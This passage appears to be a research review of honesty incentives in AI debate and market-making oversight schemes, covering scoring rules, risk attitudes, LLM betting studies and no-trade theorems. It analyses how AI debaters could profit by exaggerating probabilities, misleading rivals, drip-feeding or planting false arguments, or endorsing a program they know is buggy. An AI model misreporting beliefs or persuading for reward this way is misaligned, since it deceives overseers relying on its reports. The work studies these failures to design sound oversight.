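Suppose that, at the last bet, both debaters give the claim a probability of 0.7. If the estimator reports p, the prover bets in the direction of 0.7, and the estimator expects to lose the gap between 0.7 and p, so it does best to report 0.7. Misreporting by 0.1 adds 0.1 to its expected loss, ten times as much as under the Brier score, which gives it a strong incentive to be honest.

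If the prover knows whether the claim is true, it always bets in the right direction, so an estimator that reports a probability of p loses 1 − p when the claim is true and p when it is false. If the estimator believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 loses 0.42 on average, while reporting 1 loses only 0.30. The estimator therefore does better by exaggerating, as it would under the naive rule that gives a score of p for a true claim and 1 − p for a false one.

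A commenter on the forum post asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives the two debaters the same heuristics, which in practice would mean using the same or similar models. He thought any result of this kind needs some assurance that the estimator knows what the prover knows. Reading the estimator's report as its belief requires the same assurance.

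The prover's opening answer is even less direct evidence of what it believes. The prover is rewarded when its answer matches one drawn at random from the estimator's probability, so it should give whichever answer it expects the estimator to find more likely. Its later bets don't have to agree with that answer. Suppose the program has a bug for negative numbers that the prover knows about and the estimator has missed. The estimator gives a probability of 0.9 that the program is correct, and 0.95 that it is correct on each half of its inputs. The prover earns 0.225 on average by calling the program correct, even though it knows about the bug, and only 0.025 by calling it faulty. It can then bet that 0.95 is too high for the half with negative numbers, and it wins 0.95 when the judge finds the bug.

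The bets are therefore the better evidence of what the prover believes, but each one gives only a bound. A bet of "too high" against 0.95 shows only that the prover gives the claim a probability below 0.95, which could be 0.94. A draw from the estimator's next set of numbers settles every bet except the last, so those bets also concern the numbers rather than the claim itself. Only the last bet depends on a check from outside the debate, and even that checks what the human judge will say.

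### Predicting where a person will end up

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, also has one model state a probability and another try to profit from changing it. The first model predicts the probability that a person will answer yes to a question at the end of the procedure. The second writes an argument to move that prediction as far as possible in either direction. The first model predicts again after seeing the argument, and the two continue until the prediction stops changing or they run out of rounds. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. Training rewards the first model for how closely each of its predictions matched this final probability, and the second for how much each argument moved the prediction.

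Hubinger compares the second model to a trader who can influence the event being traded. If a share that pays 1 for "yes" costs 0.40, and the trader has an argument that would raise the probability to 0.60, the trader can spend 1 on 2.5 shares, make the argument, and hold shares worth 1.50. If the trader's best argument would lower the probability to 0.20, the trader can spend 1 on "no" shares at 0.60 each, which will be worth about 1.33 after the argument. The trader does best by making whichever argument earns the most. A price that no argument can move is therefore an estimate of what the person would think after hearing everything relevant.

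The trader has to be myopic, caring only about the gain from its current argument. Otherwise it could profit by releasing information in small pieces. It might also use a misleading point to push the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, then refute that point to bring the prediction down to 0.3. The total movement would be 1.0, whereas presenting the full facts at once would have produced a movement of 0.2. Hubinger finds the need for myopia acceptable because he thinks that most safety proposals require some form of it, and that it is easier to verify over a single step than over a whole debate.

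After training, the developers would discard the trader and use the first model to answer questions. Its answers would report its belief about a person's eventual opinion. If it is certain that a claim is false but expects the person to end up 80% convinced, its best report is 0.8. The trader's arguments reveal even less about the claim, since a true argument and a false one earn the same reward if they move the prediction equally far. Hubinger acknowledges that the process could settle on a false answer if people find the false arguments more convincing. He suggests letting the trader question earlier copies of itself about their arguments and inspect the copies' internal workings, so that it can earn rewards by exposing its own earlier lies.

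In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the person judges only one small claim at the end. The estimator's first probability is about the answer that follows from combining many such judgments, even if no person could follow the whole argument. If the debaters are equally informed and the argument is stable, this probability is closer to a belief about the question itself.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested market making with existing language models. The same model played both roles for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other. Accuracy was usually higher than with the model's first answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average gain was about 2.7 percentage points for five OpenAI models and 6.1 points for seven Qwen models. Some models got worse,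 including one that lost 3.3 points on a set of ethical dilemmas.

These gains provide little evidence about Hubinger's incentives. The researchers prompted the models rather than training them on the payoffs, so no model had learned to seek the trader's reward. They compared the final predictions with the answers in each dataset rather than with a person's considered opinion. Some of the improvement may also have come from giving a model several attempts at a question.

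### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe the first end-to-end attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. The debates used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which subclaim to debate next. More capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

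Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates for each claim. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration, using the Brier score to compare its probabilities with the judge models' answers. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In line with the theory, this schedule let the estimator adapt before the prover changed again.

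Neither debater learned much. The estimator's Brier score did not reach some of the worst values seen without training, but it fluctuated without steadily improving. Its accuracy, averaged over five iterations at a time, stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Guan and Hou thought an untrained prover would have done about as well.

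Larger models didn't fix this. With the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, the estimator's score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward hovered around zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost every claim a probability near 0.5. An estimator that always reports 0.5 receives a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether a claim is true or false, and its reports give a supervisor no information about which claims are true.

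Guan and Hou conclude that incentives and optimisation are mismatched, since a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without training ever reaching that equilibrium. They write that the debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Their measurements support the second description much better. If their prover had learned to exploit the estimator, it should have earned more reward and moved away from its starting point, but it did neither.

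Guan and Hou also call the failure structural and not a result of scale, but their experiment can't establish this. The prover had few updates, the debates were shallow, and the judge models' answers were so noisy that rewards were only weakly related to correctness. A model that can't write a relevant subclaim can't be used to test whether the protocol rewards honest ones. They themselves list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and say that the results do not refute the framework. They describe two comparison systems, one that answers directly and one that uses ordinary debate, but give no results for either. They also don't report accuracy on new questions after training.

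The payoffs also differed from the theoretical ones, so even a successful run would have left the original incentives largely untested. In the original protocol the estimator loses exactly what the prover wins, but here it had its own Brier penalty, which rewards an honest report regardless of what the prover knows. That removes the weakness of the original payment, but it requires a judge's answer for every scored subclaim, while the protocol is meant to have the judge check only one. The prover also received a bonus for correct final answers, which again depends on the judge models getting those answers right. Guan and Hou don't describe payments that grow from round to round or random draws from the estimator's probabilities, the two features that made lying unprofitable in the example of the program.

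The experiment bears on the premise that training finds the intended optimum, because the estimator did not become reliably calibrated even with a strictly proper scoring rule, direct feedback on its reports and the passage in front of it. When such a model reports 0.5, it may be uncertain or it may have failed to learn the task, and the payment rule gives no way to tell which. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the theoretical literature has ignored how a model comes to learn the right answers. Guan and Hou themselves suggest training the estimator alone, on a cleaned-up set of subclaims, until its scores improve on subclaims it hasn't seen, and only then letting a prover bet against it.

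## Risk attitudes and the size of a stake

In prover-estimator debate, the rules fix the size of every bet. Other schemes let a debater choose how much to stake. People tend to stake more when they feel surer, but the amount also depends on the bettor's attitude to risk, and an observer who sees only the stake can't separate the two.

### One belief, many stakes

Economists describe a risk attitude with a utility function, which gives the value an agent places on each level of wealth. With log utility, that value is the logarithm of wealth, so going from 100 to 200 is worth as much as going from 200 to 400. Suppose an agent with log utility can bet any fraction f of its wealth at even odds on a claim that it gives probability p. It chooses f to maximise

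p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The derivative is zero when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. At a belief of 0.6, the agent stakes 20% of its wealth.

This rule, known to gamblers as the Kelly criterion, maximises the expected growth rate of a bettor's wealth (*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, 2026). If a winning bet pays b for each unit staked, the Kelly fraction is p − (1 − p)/b.

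A more cautious agent stakes less. The usual measure of caution is relative risk aversion, written γ, which is 0 for a risk-neutral agent and 1 for log utility. When γ is constant and above 0, the best stake at even odds satisfies

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/γ).

At a belief of 0.6 and γ = 2, the right-hand side is √1.5, or about 1.22, so f is about 10%. The table gives results for four risk attitudes, all at even odds.

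| Relative risk aversion | Stake at a belief of 0.6 | Belief behind a 10% stake | Lowest belief for betting half of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | Everything | None | 0.50 |
| 1 (log utility) | 20% | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.95 |

A stake of 10% could therefore reflect a belief of 0.55, 0.60 or 0.73. A risk-neutral agent would never stake 10%, because it stakes everything or nothing.

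Refusals are also ambiguous. Suppose an agent with log utility and wealth of 100 is offered an even-odds bet of 50 on a claim that it believes with probability p. It would have 150 if it won and 50 if it lost, so it accepts only if p ln 1.5 is greater than (1 − p) ln 2, which means p must be above about 0.63. If p is 0.6, the agent refuses, even though it thinks the claim is probably true and would expect to gain 10 on average.

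The threshold also depends on the debater's wealth. For the earlier bet that risked 30 points to win 10, the threshold is 0.75 for a risk-neutral debater. With log utility, it is 0.79 for a debater with 100 points and 0.86 for one with 40. A debater that lost points earlier in the debate might therefore turn down a bet it would have accepted at the start, even if its confidence in the claim hasn't changed.

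### Wagers as a test of awareness

Psychologists have argued over the same ambiguity in people. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, proposed using bets to test whether people are conscious of what they know. Participants made a decision and then placed a high or low wager that it was right. One participant had blindsight, meaning he could respond correctly to objects in a part of his visual field where he reported seeing nothing. He did much better than chance in that area but often failed to bet high when he was right. Persaud and colleagues took this as a sign that he wasn't aware of what he knew.

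That conclusion assumes that anyone who knows they are probably right will bet high. At even odds, a high wager earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is above one half. But many people are loss-averse: a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. If losses count twice as much as gains, a person should bet high only when they are more than two-thirds sure. Someone who is consciously 60% sure would therefore bet low and seem unaware that they are probably right.

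Two experiments published in 2010 supported this objection. Fleming and Dolan varied the payoffs and the visibility of the stimuli separately, and found that the payoffs changed how people wagered even when visibility stayed the same. Dienes and Seth found that risk aversion affected wagers in a task about learning an artificial grammar, and that wagers were no more sensitive to conscious knowledge than people's stated confidence.

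Dienes and Seth also tried a bet in which participants couldn't lose anything. Participants could either win a prize if their answer was right or take a random draw with a known chance of winning the same prize. Someone who wants the prize should bet on their answer whenever they think it is more likely to win. Risk attitude doesn't affect this choice, because both options have the same possible outcomes.

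### Paying in chances of a prize

The same idea works for a stated probability. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a payment that should produce honest reports whatever the person's risk attitude. For a yes-or-no claim, it works as follows.

1. The person reports a probability r.
2. The truth comes out, and the experimenter calculates the report's squared error, which is its Brier penalty.
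3. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. The person wins a fixed prize if the squared error is below that number.

The chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error, so the person receives the Brier reward as a probability instead of an amount. Their expected utility is

u(no prize) + [u(prize) − u(no prize)] × (chance of winning).

The report can change the chance of winning, but not the utility of winning or losing. Risk attitude determines how utility varies across different amounts of money, but only two amounts are possible here, so it doesn't affect which report is best. Anyone who prefers winning to losing does best by maximising the chance of winning, which means reporting p.

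An ordinary Brier payment in money doesn't have this property. Someone with a belief of 0.8, log utility and no wealth apart from the payment does best by reporting about 0.70, because a lower report raises the amount they get if the claim is false. Under the binarised rule, their best report is 0.8.

*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, traces the idea to Roth and Malouf, who in 1979 suggested paying participants in lottery tickets. It shows that the rule works even if people don't maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one. The rule fails if a person has some other interest in whether the event happens.

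They also tested the rule on 153 students in Japan, who knew how many balls of each colour were in an urn and reported the probability of drawing a particular colour. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 percentage points under the binarised rule and 13 under the ordinary quadratic one. More risk-averse students gave reports closer to 50% under the quadratic rule but not under the binarised one. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the results held up when each participant saw only one of the rules. Economists widely adopted the binarised rule, and one study used it to measure the beliefs of people at debating competitions.

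### How people respond to the binarised rule

Later evidence was less favourable. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, gave students the probability that a red urn had been selected and asked them to report it back. Every group heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8. One group could also see exactly how each possible report would affect that chance.

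The group given the extra numbers misreported the probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a group without them. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and the informed group tended to err towards the middle. In another group, which learned about the payoffs from feedback after each round, misreporting rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

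The payoffs may explain this, because shading a report toward 50–50 slightly lowers the overall chance of the prize but greatly raises it when the less likely urn has been selected. If the probability of red is 0.8, an honest report gives a 96% chance of the prize when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue, or 84% overall. A report of 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. One participant explained that they mostly stuck to 50–50 because it gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn had been selected.

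Earlier researchers had often blamed risk aversion when reports drifted towards the middle. Risk aversion shouldn't matter under the binarised rule, and when Danz and colleagues measured participants' risk attitudes separately, those attitudes didn't predict who misreported. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull towards the middle, though many people still misreported. Some participants probably failed to combine the two chances correctly, and others may have wanted a reasonable chance of winning whether or not the event happened.

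Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of chances without asking about their beliefs. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded from a wider review that the incentives in the most popular methods of measuring beliefs discourage truthful reports. Their 2022 paper suggests asking coarser questions, such as whether a probability is above 30%, with larger consequences for a wrong answer. In a debate, this would give a clearer incentive but a less precise answer than a scored probability.

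### Risk attitude in a trained model

What a risk attitude means for an AI debater depends on whether the stakes played any part in its training. Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximise average total reward, and a model that achieves this is risk-neutral about reward, because an extra point adds the same amount to the average however many points the model already has.

The designer can still change the model's attitude to risk in points or coins by choosing how to convert them into reward. If reward equals the number of coins, the best policy at fixed odds is to stake the maximum or nothing. If reward is the logarithm of the final number of coins, the best policy is to stake Kelly fractions. An observer who knows the conversion can then infer the model's belief from its stake, provided that training has found the best policy and hasn't introduced distortions.

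A risk-neutral model does not need the binarised rule, which would only make training noisier. Suppose a debater believes a claim with probability 0.8 and reports 0.8. An ordinary Brier reward is 0.96 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false, so its average is 0.84 and its variance is 0.058. The binarised rule instead awards a prize of 1 with probability 0.96 if the claim is true and 0.36 if it is false. The average is still 0.84, but the variance rises to 0.134, so training would need more debates to detect the same difference between a good report and a bad one.

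### Risk attitude in a prompted model

If a model is only told in its prompt that coins are at stake, winning doesn't change its weights or bring it any reward. It chooses a stake the same way it produces any other text, drawing on what it learned in training, which included a great deal of writing about how people gamble. Researchers can still describe a pattern in its choices as a risk attitude, but the description is useful only if the pattern is stable.

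Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, separated how risky a model thought a situation was from how it then acted. Six models and 100 people steered a simulated drone through wind, assigned priorities to hospital patients and invested in a portfolio. They rated the danger in each case from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how cautiously they acted at each level of perceived danger. Five of the six models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

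Even with a stable ranking, an observer would need to know how much a particular model stakes at each level of belief to convert its stake into a probability. But Sun and colleagues found that the strength of a model's response to danger varied between tasks. In the drone task, the models rated the danger after they finished flying, so their choices may have influenced the ratings.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated average returns and levels of risk. All were risk-averse, to different degrees. They never preferred an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk, and their rankings were mostly consistent. But when the two options were identical, many models strongly favoured one label over the other, and adding a third, clearly worse option changed how strongly they preferred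 one of the original two.

Buchanan and Foster note that these effects change a model's choice only when it is close to indifferent. This is a serious problem for measuring belief, because a series of bets is used to find the price at which the model is indifferent between accepting and declining. The order of the options could shift that price without changing what the model believes.

Other studies conflict even on whether models are cautious. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini made more cautious lottery choices than the people they were meant to imitate. But in one task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), models from Anthropic and DeepSeek were strongly risk-seeking, while a GPT model and a Gemini model were risk-averse. The studies used different tasks and model versions,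 so an observer can't safely apply an estimate from either to a debate.

A developer might do better to set a debater's risk attitude than to measure it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. But they tested this on investments with stated risks, whereas a debater would have to apply the same attitude to claims whose probability it had estimated itself.

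### What language models do with imaginary coins

Even if we don't know a model's risk attitude, its larger stakes might go with its more reliable claims. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had six models answer 100 mathematics and logic questions, and asked three other models to predict which answers would be right. In one version the predictors only said yes or no, and in the other they also bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction at even odds. Todasco gave them a million coins to start with and told them to finish with as many as possible. Each predictor went through each version three times, for a total of 5,400 predictions per version.

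Larger bets were right more often. Predictions were correct 73.9% of the time for stakes of up to 1,000 coins, 76.0% for stakes up to 10,000, and 89.1% for stakes up to 40,000. Of the 170 largest bets, 168 (98.8%) were correct.

Betting did not significantly improve overall accuracy, which was 81.5% with coins and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). Predictors with coins improved faster over the four rounds, but they started lower, at 75.3% compared with 79.4% for those without.

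Some of the link between stakes and accuracy comes from pooling the rounds. A predictor made 150 bets per round and couldn't stake more than it owned, so its average bet in the first round was at most about 6,700 coins. By the last round, the average predictor had 4.3 million coins and could bet over 28,000 on each prediction, and accuracy had risen to 87.2%. Small bets were therefore more likely to come from early rounds, when the predictors knew less about the models they were judging. In one first round, Qwen 3 Max bet a single coin on all 150 predictions and got 70% of them right. These bets make up about a sixth of the category for the smallest bets, and because they were all the same size, they don't show which predictions it was surer of.

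Growing wealth can't fully explain why larger bets were more accurate, since the largest bets were more accurate than the average in any round. The stakes therefore probably carried some information about confidence, and comparing bets within each round would show how much. Todasco's control version recorded only yes or no, so a third version that asked for a probability would be needed to show whether betting reveals more than asking directly.

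The intermediate stakes are also odd given these instructions. In the first round, a predictor maximising its expected coins would have staked the maximum on its ten or so surest predictions and almost nothing on the others. The stakes were informative because the models behaved more like careful human gamblers. Training them to maximise coins could push a few bets to the maximum and the rest to the minimum, removing much of that information.

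Stakes also depend on things other than belief. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models gambled with either a fixed bet of $10 or a bet of any amount from $5 to $100. When they could choose the amount, the share of their balance that they bet rose by 58% after a single loss and by 28% after a single win. If the odds stay the same, neither a loss nor a win is a reason to change a belief about the next bet.

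The size of a stake may even be an error. *KellyBench* (2026), which tested models on long sequences of football bets, found that nearly all of them discussed Kelly staking in their reasoning, but many then used flat stakes or round numbers. One model, Kimi K2.5, wrote a correct function for calculating Kelly stakes but never managed to run it. It ended by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

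### Similar forecasts, different stakes

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four models to search the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches, give probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and bet up to $100 of imaginary money. All four gave the same result the highest probability in 92% of matches. Their probabilities were also very close to those implied by the bookmakers' odds, but their bets differed much more from one model to another.

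| Model | Bets | Total staked | Average bet | Correlation of stake with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $1,519 | $21 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $1,471 | $27 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $8,660 | $84 | 0.54 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $6,305 | $61 | 0.85 |

The forecasts don't support the conclusion that Gemini was about four times as sure of its picks as Claude, though the bets alone might suggest it. An $84 bet was normal for Gemini but would have been exceptional for Claude, so comparing the amounts mostly compares their betting habits.

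Claude's negative correlation could be rational, because a good bettor may stake more on a result it thinks is less likely. The right stake depends on how far the bettor's probability differs from the one implied by the odds. Suppose a model gives an outsider a 30% chance of winning when the odds imply 25%, so that a winning bet makes a profit of 3 for each unit staked. The Kelly fraction is 0.30 − 0.70/3, or about 7% of wealth. If the model gives the favourite in another match a 60% chance and the odds also imply 60%, it should bet nothing. More than half of Claude's bets went against the bookmakers' favourite, and Ding and colleagues say that it staked more on such bets because it thought they were good value. Its stakes were therefore not meant to show which team it expected to win. It lost 18% of the money it staked, so its judgement of value was poor or unlucky.

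Ding and colleagues describe Grok's betting as Kelly-like because it staked more when it was more confident. But its stakes correlated only weakly (0.13) with the gap between its own probabilities and the bookmakers'. A Kelly bettor's stakes depend on that gap, so Grok may just have been betting more on favourites. In a debate, an observer would likewise need to know the odds a debater faced before inferring anything from the size of its stake. The observer would learn more by comparing that stake with the same debater's bets on claims whose probabilities are already known.

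## What it means when both sides accept a zero-sum bet

A football bettor bets against odds that a bookmaker has posted for everyone, but a debater may be betting against its rival in the debate. Competing with the rival might tempt the debater to misstate its probability, and the rival's willingness to bet might give the debater a reason to change its mind.

### Paying each debater the difference in scores

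Debaters can compete and still have reason to report honestly. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster its own proper score minus the average score of the others. With two debaters, each receives its own score minus its rival's, so the payments sum to zero. An honest report is still best because a debater can't change its rival's score, as in Barnes and Christiano's comparison of log scores.

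Suppose debater A gives a claim a probability of 0.7, debater B gives it 0.4, and both report honestly under the Brier reward. If the claim is true, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.64, so A gains the difference, 0.27. If the claim is false, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.84, so A loses 0.33. By its own belief, A expects to gain 0.7 × 0.27 − 0.3 × 0.33, or 0.09. If A exaggerated and reported 0.9, it would expect to gain only 0.05.

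The payment has to subtract the rival's result, because multiplying by it can remove the incentive to report honestly. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster whose payment is its Brier reward multiplied by its rival's report. If the rival always knows the answer, it reports 0 whenever the claim is false, and the forecaster gets nothing, whatever it reported. Only the cases where the claim is true affect the forecaster's payment, so it does best by always reporting 1.

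Rewarding debaters by the difference between their scores gives them a reason to mislead each other. Suppose A and B would both report 0.7, but A has a misleading argument that would move B to 0.4. Using it would gain A 0.09 on average, even though A would still report its own belief honestly. If A received only its own score, it would gain nothing from misleading B. The designer could remove this incentive by collecting reports before the debate starts, but those reports would leave out anything the debaters learned from each other.

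### When only the higher score wins

The incentive changes if the debater with the higher score wins a fixed prize. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1.

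Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters who give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 0.8 wins only when the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The 99.99% report in Barnes and Christiano's example works for the same reason.

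People exploit this in real contests. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a competition on the data science site Kaggle to predict the games of a US college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The probabilities he submitted were therefore not simply his beliefs about the teams.

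Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best choice if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. Their remedy is a lottery. With two forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, it works like this:

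Chance of winning = 1/2 + 1/2 × (own score − rival's score)

The forecaster who believes 0.8 now has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports honestly and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95. Like the binarised scoring rule, the lottery works whatever her attitude to risk. But it can't use the log score, which Barnes and Christiano preferred, because that score has no lower limit.

The lottery also often gives the prize to the less accurate forecaster. If the true probability is 0.8, the better forecaster in this example wins only 50.5% of the time. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honesty can do better.

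With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Forecasters do best by reporting honestly only if learning about one event wouldn't change their beliefs about the others, which is rarely true of the steps in an argument. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that standard learning algorithms can find a nearly optimal forecaster from fewer events, if the organiser accepts incentives for reports that are only approximately truthful.

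A developer that rewards debaters with the score difference itself could still bring the problem back by training several debaters and keeping only the highest scorer. On a small set of claims, a debater that exaggerates has a better chance of finishing first, even if none of the debaters was trying to win a contest.

### Bets that need no outside money

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended score differences to players who choose their own stakes. Each player puts money into a pot and reports a probability. A player's profit is

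stake × (own score − average score of all players, weighted by stake).

Suppose one debater stakes 30 points and reports a 0.9 probability that a claim is true, while the other stakes 10 and reports 0.4. With the Brier reward, the first debater gains about 2.6 points from the second if the claim is true and loses about 4.9 to it if the claim is false. The total paid out always equals the total staked, no debater can lose more than their stake, and none can gain by splitting a stake between several accounts. A risk-neutral debater who has already chosen a stake does best by reporting honestly.

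A debater that states its probability separately from its stake can stake less if it dislikes risk, and the observer doesn't have to work out the probability from the stake.

But a player can make money in such a game without knowing anything about the claim. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that a player can profit whatever the outcome if the others disagree. Suppose two debaters report 0.4 and 0.9, and a third, with an equal stake, reports their average, 0.65. The third debater's Brier reward will be 0.0625 above the average of the other two whether the claim is true or false.

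Lambert and colleagues also proved that every player who reports honestly can expect, based on their own beliefs, not to lose money. In the earlier example, A expected to gain 0.09 from B, and B, with a belief of 0.4, expected to gain 0.09 from A. They can't both be right, since their gains must add up to zero. Both can still expect to gain because the proof assumes that each player's belief stays fixed, whatever the other players do.

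### Why a willing opponent is bad news

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to a claim if they start with the same probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probability for the claim. Common knowledge means that both know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence and never share it. If their probabilities still differed, each person could learn something from the other's and would have a reason to revise their own.

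Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to trade. Their theorem has four main premises:

- Nobody has a reason to trade apart from private information. For example, nobody needs insurance.
- Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how to interpret evidence, meaning how likely each piece of it would be if a claim were true or false.
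- It is common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable.

Under these conditions, private information can't make anyone strictly prefer to trade. If everyone is even slightly risk-averse, no trade takes place. Someone who is offered a purely speculative bet should ask why the other person wants to make it. The economist Milton Harris called this result the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

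Suppose two debaters, A and B, each initially give a claim a probability of 0.5. Each then receives a private clue that is right 70% of the time. A's clue indicates that the claim is true, so A raises its probability to 0.7. B's clue indicates that the claim is false, so B lowers its probability to 0.3. They can now bet 10 points at even odds, with A backing the claim and B opposing it. Based only on its own clue, each expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points.

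But A should realise that B would take the other side only if B's clue said the claim was false. The clues are equally reliable, so they cancel out:

Odds that the claim is true = (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 1

A's belief returns to 0.5 and its expected gain falls to zero. The same reasoning applies to B. If betting deducted 0.1 points from each side, each would expect to lose 0.1 points, so neither would accept.

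The bet still fails if A has a better clue. If A's clue is right 90% of the time and both debaters know this, the two clues together give the claim a probability of about 0.79. A would still want to bet at even odds, but B should refuse as soon as it sees that A is willing. Changing the odds enough to attract B would make A refuse.

The debaters have to follow this reasoning further than it may appear. Milgrom and Stokey give an example in which one of five clues comes up, with these probabilities:

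| Clue | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Suppose clue 3 comes up. Ann learns only that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the claim is two-thirds likely to be true. Ben learns only that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks it is two-thirds likely to be false. Ann considers what Ben would do if the clue were 4. He would know only that it was 4 or 5, and would still think the claim more likely false than true. He would seem willing to bet whether the clue was 3 or 4, so Ann might conclude that she can learn nothing from his acceptance.

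However, Ben would also think about Ann. She would recognise clue 5 and refuse to back the claim. So if Ben knew that the clue was 4 or 5, he should realise that Ann would bet only if it was 4, when the claim is 75% likely to be true, and he should refuse. If he accepts, Ann can infer that the clue is 3, not 4, and that the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Two bettors who each stop reasoning one step earlier will both accept and both expect to profit.

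### What an observer can learn from a rival's bet

The no-trade argument implies that a debater may refuse a bet even when its private belief favors taking it. In the example with two clues, A privately gives the claim a probability of 0.7. That probability would fall to 0.5 if A knew that B was willing to bet, so A refuses an even-odds bet if there is any fee. An observer using the simple threshold would wrongly conclude that A's private probability was no higher than about 0.5.

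A designer could avoid this by taking the other side of each bet. If the designer offered the same odds on every claim, A would learn nothing about this claim from the offer and would accept. Lambert and colleagues wanted a system that needed no outside money, but a designer who settles bets in training reward doesn't have that constraint.

Compulsory reports can also reveal debaters' private beliefs, even when neither debater has a reason to enter the game voluntarily. Suppose A and B must report at the same time, and each receives its own Brier reward minus the other's. A can't expect to gain from this. If B has the same clue, their reports will match, and if B has the opposite clue, their reports will be equally far from the truth on average. But A's best report is still 0.7, because it has to report before learning anything from B.

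### Two copies of one model

AI debates often use two copies of the same model, which fit some of the theorem's premises better than people do. The copies have the same weights, so before they receive their instructions they have the same background knowledge and interpret evidence in the same ways. If they then accept opposite sides of an even-odds bet, the disagreement must come from the instructions or something later.

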